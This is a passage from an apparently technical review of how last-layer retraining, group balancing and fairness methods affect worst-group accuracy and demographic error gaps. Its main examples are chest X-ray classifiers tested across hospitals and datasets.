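In 2023, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Abhishek Kumar reported that retraining the last layer could help even if the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They called this a "free lunch" because it seemed to need neither group labels nor better data. Hill and colleagues expected neural collapse to explain it. They reasoned that training draws each class's features together around a centre that mostly reflects the majority, which biases the last layer. The features of held-out examples have not collapsed, so a new layer fitted to them could find the max-margin boundary, which under some conditions also has the best worst-group accuracy.

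Their experiments did not support this. They tracked NC1, the measure of collapse from the previous section, in a ResNet-50 on the image datasets and in BERT on the text datasets. NC1 fell in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

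This measurement could miss collapse in the features that the last layer receives. Hill and colleagues used 100,352 numbers per image (2,048 features at each of 49 positions), but a ResNet-50 averages over the positions before its last layer. Those averages could collapse while the features at individual positions still vary. With so many numbers per image, an exact calculation would need about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated NC1 from a few random vectors $z$. The estimate relies on the average of $z^\top A z$ being equal to the trace of $A$ when the coordinates of $z$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

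The second part of the hypothesis also failed. The new last layer had not reached the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. Theory predicts slow convergence. In the worst case, the error after $t$ steps shrinks like $\log\log t/\log t$, which falls by only about a third between a thousand steps and a million. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53 across the four datasets.

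### Group balance explains the gains

Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups, from 0.05 to 1. They set this ratio separately for the data used to train the network and for the held-out data, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. They also included the held-out examples in standard training to make the comparison fair.

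Retraining gave substantial gains only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data. When the ratio was lower, retraining reduced worst-group accuracy. A network whose last layer was retrained at a given ratio also did about as well as one trained entirely at that ratio, especially on CivilComments.

They also computed the correlation between the worst-group accuracies of standard training and retraining, once for each of the five held-out ratios.

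| Dataset | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| CelebA | 0.74 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| MultiNLI | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than the direct comparison. Each uses only five ratios, and the correlation could be high even if one method were always ten points worse.

The pattern also held without artificial group ratios. On all four benchmarks, retraining on held-out data with the original imbalance either reduced worst-group accuracy or changed it by less than one standard deviation. Tests with a Swin Transformer, a different type of image network, gave similar results on Waterbirds and CelebA. But an even balance is not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1.

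The apparently free improvement from retraining the last layer therefore had ordinary causes. On CelebA and CivilComments, the 2023 study balanced the classes by upsampling when it trained the whole network, which can severely reduce worst-group accuracy as training continues. Refitting a linear layer on fixed features is more stable, so retraining recovered accuracy that the baseline had lost. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, which already has balanced backgrounds. The same explanation fits AFR, because its weights shift the balance towards the minority. With $\gamma = 0$, AFR reduces to balancing the classes.

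Retraining is still useful in practice when the first stage used a poor choice of class balancing, because class-balanced retraining could recover the worst-group accuracy of the best class-balanced network. A hospital could therefore correct an existing model with a modest set of labelled scans, as long as the model's features are good enough.

### A control for geometric methods

An improvement that follows a change in the representation may come from rebalancing. To test a geometric method that uses balanced held-out data, researchers should also fit a new last layer to the original features, using the same examples and weights. Only the difference between the two results can be attributed to the change in geometry. For methods that retrain the encoder, a suitable control is Group DRO or reweighting with the same group information, as in the comparison between CnC and Group DRO in the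 previous section.

The geometry of the representation can still matter when the balance of the data stays the same. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) compares linear classifiers fitted to raw, standardised and whitened representations, with the shortcut correlated with the label in both training and validation data. Whitening removes the advantage that a penalty on large weights gives to high-variance features. It generally improved worst-group accuracy but made little difference on MultiNLI, possibly because the features it weakened there were not the shortcut.

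Changing the encoder can also damage information that other tasks need. *BiasFlow* (2026) adds a geometric penalty to several methods, including DFR and Group DRO, and compares each combination with the original method. Some combinations were up to 13.2 points less accurate at recognising an open mouth and up to 9.9 points less accurate at recognising black hair, although both attributes are only weakly correlated with being male. Retraining only the last layer avoids this risk because the features stay the same.

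### When the core feature is missing

A new last layer cannot use a core feature that the encoder has failed to represent. Retraining the last layer on balanced data can reveal this problem. If the retrained network is much less accurate than one trained without the shortcut, the encoder's features are probably inadequate. On coloured digits with a perfect shortcut, accuracy was 77.3% after retraining the last layer, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the shortcut.

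One cause is a shortcut with almost no exceptions, as in the XOR theorem and the images of cars and trucks. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that their simulations with more exceptions support DFR, because a new last layer could give more weight to the units that learned the core feature.

Retraining the last layer also works less well when a network has learned its features from too little data. Kirichenko and colleagues started their image networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet. When they started from random weights instead, retraining the last layer on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, worst-group accuracy still reached 85.0% from random weights. An ImageNet network whose features had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% on Waterbirds with a new last layer. The bird features that networks seemed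 to keep despite learning the shortcut therefore came largely from pretraining.

A network can reach high training accuracy without learning the core feature, by memorising the exceptions to the shortcut. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small share of a network's neurons. Interfering with those neurons greatly reduced accuracy on minority examples but barely affected it on majority examples.

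Memorisation may also explain why DFR works better with new data. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced set of CelebA images that the encoder had already been trained on, worst-group accuracy was 80.7%. When they left the minority groups out of the encoder's training and used them only for the last layer, it was 89.0%. Training the encoder on photographs of blond men seems to have made those photographs less useful for retraining the last layer.

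A new last layer cannot always change what a model relies on, even after large-scale pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

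The evidence is more favourable for models trained on both images and text. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) uses the text encoder's description of each class to find the task directions, then projects them out of the image features. A classifier trained on the remaining features has to rely more on shortcuts, so its mistakes help identify the minority groups. Correcting for these groups improved worst-group accuracy over earlier methods that had no group labels for training. The number of parameters tuned was less than 0.01% of the number in the model, so most of the useful features must already have been there. But a model that represents birds and faces well may lack the features needed to recognise a rare disease.

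## Whether smaller gaps persist in new data

Steps 5 and 6 of the argument require that, after a change to the representation, the classifier errs more equally across groups and continues to do so at another hospital. In the largest test of both steps, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections. Several methods closed gaps in Boston without much loss of overall performance, but a small gap in Boston reliably predicted a small gap elsewhere in only about half of the settings.

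### Closing the gap in Boston

The study's four tasks are detecting effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart, and predicting "No Finding". Yang and colleagues paired each task with each of four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together) and used six training methods, each with 12 settings and three random seeds. The methods were standard training, resampling the groups, Group DRO, two kinds of adversarial training (one on all patients together, one within each class), and a method that averages a network's weights over training and ignores groups.

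With standard training, the gap in missed disease between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points. Among other kinds of images, photographs of the eye had a 43-point gap in missed retinopathy between two age groups, while the gaps in skin images were below two points.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger fairness gaps. The correlation between a probe's AUC and the gap was 0.82 for age in "No Finding", 0.81 for age in enlarged hearts, 0.71 for race in effusion and 0.59 for sex in pneumothorax. Comparing many networks trained on the same task gives better evidence than a single successful probe. But the networks differed in settings such as the learning rate, which could affect both the encoding and the gap. Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing is better suited to showing a cause because it changes the encoding directly.

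Some networks trained with Group DRO or an adversary had almost no gap. The rate at which standard networks missed enlarged hearts was about 20 percentage points higher in one age group than in the other, and the best alternative closed this gap with a similar overall AUC. Resampling narrowed gaps only in some settings.

The smaller fairness gaps came with drawbacks that the AUC does not measure, including larger differences in calibration error between groups. Among "No Finding" networks, the correlation between the fairness gap and the difference in calibration error was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together.

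This conflict has a mathematical cause. In the earlier example, where 30% of one group and 10% of another were sick, diagnosing everyone with the mark satisfied equalised odds. But patients with the mark had a 63% chance of disease in the first group and 31% in the second, so no single risk score for the mark can be correct in both groups. A doctor who used a single score and treated everyone above a fixed risk would overtreat one group or undertreat the other.

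Fairer networks also had lower average precision, which summarises how many of a model's positive predictions are correct at different thresholds. Their F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of positive cases found, were lower too. Yang and colleagues found both differences for "No Finding" and for effusion.

### Levelling down

A smaller gap can mean that one group's error rate fell or that the other's rose. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer. Suppose the model finds 80% of future cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients. Lowering the threshold for Black patients raises their figure to 70% but leads to more unnecessary scans. If further false alarms are unacceptable, the developer can still close the gap by raising the threshold for white patients until the model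 finds only 70% of their cancers too. The model then misses ten more of every 100 cancers in white patients without helping any Black patients.

Fairness methods tend to lower one group's rate while raising the other's, because they usually look for the most accurate classifier with equal rates. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some. Raising one group all the way to the other's level would require changing predictions that are more likely to be correct. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group.

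In deep networks, fairness methods can make results worse for everyone. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared fairness methods on CelebA, with gender as the group attribute. The table shows true positive rates averaged over 13 tasks, such as recognising eyeglasses or a smile. In each task, the "higher" group is the gender with the higher rate, and the "lower" group is the other.

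| Method | Higher group (%) | Lower group (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One network per task** | | | |
| Standard training | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.5 |
| Penalty on the gap | 56.1 | 52.3 | 3.8 |
| Balancing with generated faces | 70.4 | 61.3 | 9.1 |
| **One network for all tasks** | | | |
| Standard training | 72.3 | 57.1 | 15.2 |
| Adversary | 59.6 | 40.7 | 18.9 |
| Reweighting | 67.4 | 59.7 | 7.7 |
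| Separate classifier for each group | 75.6 | 66.1 | 9.6 |

The penalty reduced the gap by 70%, but the higher group lost 18 points and the lower group lost 9. Balancing with generated faces narrowed the gap, almost entirely by making the higher group worse off. The adversary made results worse for both groups and widened the gap.

Reweighting and separate classifiers raised the lower group's rate. However, the lower of the two groups' accuracies fell slightly, from 89.5% to 89.1% with reweighting and to 88.9% with separate classifiers, so both methods probably also produced more false positives.

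Zietlow and colleagues trace the losses to the same problem that weakened Group DRO. When a network fits every training image, a fairness penalty has almost no training errors to correct, so gaps on new images come from differences in how well the network generalises to each group. The researchers recommend measuring fairness on held-out data and judging a method by its performance on the group it serves worst.

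Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found a similar pattern in medical images. They gradually increased the weight of an adversary and of two penalties on differences between the groups' scores. With enough weight, all three methods equalised both error rates across ethnic groups, but AUC fell and calibration worsened in every group. Whenever a method detected a larger share of positive cases, it also produced more false positives. No method did better on the worst-performing group than standard training with equal group sizes.

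This result is less favourable than the one in Boston, although both studies used MIMIC-CXR. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues measured the gap in one error rate, which is easier to close than gaps in both. They also searched many networks for the best trade-offs. They still warn that enforcing equalised odds often causes levelling down.

Some of the gap may come from errors in the labels rather than from the network. Software assigns the "No Finding" labels in MIMIC-CXR based on radiologists' reports. Zhang and colleagues found that this label was correct for only 64.1% of 1,200 reports checked by a radiologist. It was least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40, with no significant difference by sex or ethnicity. The classifiers also performed worst for the oldest patients. Changing the representation cannot correct the labels, and if the test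 labels are wrong too, the measured gap may differ from the real one.

### Why the impossibility proof still holds

Jones and colleagues proved, under assumptions discussed earlier, that removing group information cannot help when training and test data come from the same distribution. Their result concerns how well a representation predicts the label, whereas a fairness gap is a difference between two groups' error rates. The gap can shrink even when predictions get worse. For example, the CelebA penalty made the gap much smaller but made predictions worse for both groups.

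A method can reduce one type of error for the disadvantaged group without adding information, for example by lowering the threshold so that the model misses fewer sick patients but raises more false alarms. In Boston, the fairest networks had about the same AUC as standard ones, which is consistent with the proof. The proof does not apply to the other hospitals because their data follow a different distribution.

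Jones and colleagues trace much of the confusion to researchers using the same methods for different aims. Some want equal rates, some want the best possible performance for each group on data like the training data, and some want that performance on new data without the original bias. Group-independent representations were designed for equal rates, so achieving equal rates is weak evidence that they will help with the other two aims.

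### Ten medical datasets

A method that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) therefore trained more than 7,000 networks to compare standard training with ten other methods on ten medical datasets, including X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. For each combination of dataset and attribute, they ranked the methods by overall AUC, by AUC in the worst group and by the gap between groups, then tested whether the average ranks differed.

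No method was significantly better than standard training on any of these measures. This was also true when networks trained on one of the two X-ray collections were tested on the other, and when the same was done with two sets of brain scans. Some methods that ranked above standard training on the original data ranked below it on the new data.

The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the methods have no effect. Four of the datasets have fewer than 500 images or scans, a fifth, made up of brain scans, is only slightly larger, and a test based on ranks ignores the size of each improvement. But the benchmark makes it hard to recommend any of these methods for medical images in general. Zong and colleagues suggest that each method corrects one cause of bias, while real datasets mix several.

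SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training and uses no group labels, had the best average rank for the worst-performing group. It tended to improve results for all groups, but sometimes widened the gap because the better-served group gained more. That can still be the better outcome for a diagnostic model, since a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another. The gap matters more if the model allocates a limited number of intensive care beds.

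A standard network is Pareto optimal if no other candidate does better for one group without doing worse for another. Choosing the Pareto-optimal network with the highest worst-group AUC gave significantly better worst-group results than choosing the network with the highest overall AUC, and the loss in overall AUC was not significant. A study that selects its new method by worst-group AUC but its baseline by average performance can therefore mistake the benefit of selection for a benefit of the method.

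### Moving to other hospitals

To test step 6, Yang and colleagues applied the networks trained in Boston to X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher overall AUC in Boston also had a higher overall AUC elsewhere, but their fairness elsewhere was much harder to predict from their fairness in Boston.

For effusion and age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap in the new data was 0.98, so choosing a network for its small gap in Boston worked very well. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, meaning networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another three. Only CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR record race, so the results for race come from a single outside collection.

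An identity shows where a new gap comes from. If $E_g$ is the error rate of group $g$ at the old hospital and $E'_g$ its error rate at the new one, then

$$E'_1 - E'_2 = (E_1 - E_2) + (E'_1 - E_1) - (E'_2 - E_2)$$

The gap on new data equals the gap on the original data plus the difference between the two groups' changes in error. In one example, a standard network trained on CheXpert misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at rates only 0.1 points apart. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

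The identity always holds, so it does not explain why women's error rate rose more. It does show that a gap can appear in new data even after a method closes the original one. If group 1 starts with an error rate 10 points higher than group 2's, and moving to new data raises group 1's rate by five points more, the new gap is 15 points. A method that closed the original gap completely, but did not change how the move affects each group, would still leave a gap of five points.

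*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity or equalised odds after every possible shift in the population. For these two criteria, this rules out the proposal in *Learning Fair Representations* that a regulator could compute representations that any company could safely use. For example, suppose a representation distinguishes two kinds of applicant, and a company accepts one kind and rejects the other. If the population then changes so that most of group A are the accepted kind and most of group B are the rejected kind, the groups' acceptance rates will differ, which violates demographic parity. The theorem is about the worst case, so a representation may still work well for the hospitals that use it.

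### Choosing a network before seeing the new patients

A hospital that buys a model may have no labelled images of its own to help it choose the fairest version. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules that choose a network using only data from the original hospital. They first excluded networks whose overall AUC was more than 5% below that of the best standard network. They then compared the chosen network's gap with the smallest gap any network achieved on the new data, for 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute.

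Choosing the network from which a probe predicted the attribute least accurately gave a smaller average gap in the new data than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the networks with the smallest Boston gap for each training method, those trained adversarially on all patients together had the smallest average gap in the new data.

This is the strongest evidence for removing group information, and it has a plausible explanation. A network can have a small gap in Boston because its errors happen to balance out among Boston's patients, and a different mix of patients would upset that balance. A network that barely represents age is less able to use a link between age and disease that varies between hospitals.

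The evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-93}$ for the comparison between the two selection rules, but a rank test on 42 results per rule cannot produce a value that small. They seem to have applied the test to 1,000 random resamples of those results, and drawing more resamples would shrink the p-value without adding data. The 42 settings also share datasets and networks, so their results are not independent. Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that adversarial networks were only slightly fairer on new patients than networks trained to do better on the worst-performing group.

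According to the same article, the researchers advise testing any outside model on local patients and training on local data when there is enough. When Yang and colleagues published their study in 2024, they noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require testing at outside hospitals. A developer could therefore show that a model was fair on the developer's own data without showing that it would be fair where doctors use it.

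### Distorting the training images

Changing the data can also make group information harder to use. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on X-rays they had rotated by up to 90 degrees, slanted, shrunk and bent with a fisheye effect. The method needs no group labels. With distorted images, the AUC for recognising Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, but the AUC for recognising sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986.

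Training a disease classifier this way reportedly reduced differences in error rate by 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex. These reductions are relative, and the changes in percentage points are small.

| Attribute | Original gap (points) | Distorted training images | Distorted test images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Age | 20.8 | 17.9 | 18.1 |
| Sex | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

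The confidence intervals are much wider than these differences. For race, the interval runs from 1.0 to 10.0 points before the change and from 0.7 to 9.7 after. The difference in AUC between age groups grew from 0.114 to 0.125.

It is also doubtful that hiding demographic information caused the improvement. The largest relative reduction was for sex, which networks could still recognise almost perfectly in distorted images. Wang and colleagues also averaged the original network's predictions over 12 distorted copies of each test image, without retraining it, and this reduced the gaps about as much (last column of the table). Averaging may reduce the gaps simply by making individual predictions less erratic.

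### Pretraining on artificial patients

More data can help a network learn core features for groups that are rare in the original collection. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) built RoentGen-v2, which generates chest X-rays from a description of the findings and the patient's age, sex and race. For each report in their MIMIC-CXR training set, they requested versions for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, which gave them 565,154 artificial images.

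Researchers trained a disease classifier first on artificial X-rays and then on about 66,000 real ones. Its AUC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.798, compared with 0.772 for a network that started from ImageNet weights and trained only on the real X-rays. Its AUC was also higher in all four outside collections, for example 0.726 versus 0.661 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Mixing artificial and real images in a single training stage helped less.

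The next table compares the best- and worst-served subgroups. The underdiagnosis gap is the difference in how often the network calls sick patients healthy.

| Test data | Subgroups | Underdiagnosis gap (points) | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | sex and race | 26.0 → 21.0 | 0.149 → 0.149 |
| CheXpert | sex and race | 12.3 → 9.9 | 0.051 → 0.038 |
| MIMIC-CXR | sex and age | 61.4 → 51.9 | 0.110 → 0.104 |
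| CheXpert | sex and age | 43.4 → 34.6 | 0.114 → 0.085 |
| NIH | sex and age | 34.9 → 26.9 | 0.210 → 0.168 |
| PadChest (Spain) | sex and age | 60.3 → 49.0 | 0.295 → 0.315 |

The underdiagnosis gap narrowed in all six comparisons, by an average of 19%. AUC improved in every subgroup except Asian women on MIMIC-CXR, for whom it did not change significantly, so the narrowing does not seem to come from worse performance in the better-served groups. On PadChest, AUC rose in all subgroups, but the gap between them grew. The remaining gaps are as large as 52 points.

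These results are more encouraging for patients than those of most methods that edit representations, but they do not show that the network relied less on shortcuts. Moroianu and colleagues suggest that varied artificial data could make representations depend less on demographics. However, their quality check kept only images in which other networks recognised the requested sex and race, which may have made race easier to detect. The comparison also changes both the amount of X-ray data and its demographic balance. Pretraining on the same number of artificial images with the original mix of patients would separate the two effects.

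The generator was also trained on MIMIC-CXR, and the classifiers' labels came from the same kind of software that Zhang and colleagues found unreliable. Adding more artificial images cannot correct any errors that those images reproduce from the original data.

Medical foundation models, large networks pretrained for many tasks, also rely on more data. *FairMedFM* (2024) benchmarks 20 of them using 17 datasets and six methods for reducing unfairness, and describes work on their fairness as still at an early stage. Scale alone may not hide demographic information, since the general-purpose X-ray network discussed earlier separated men and women more clearly than the one trained only on CheXpert.
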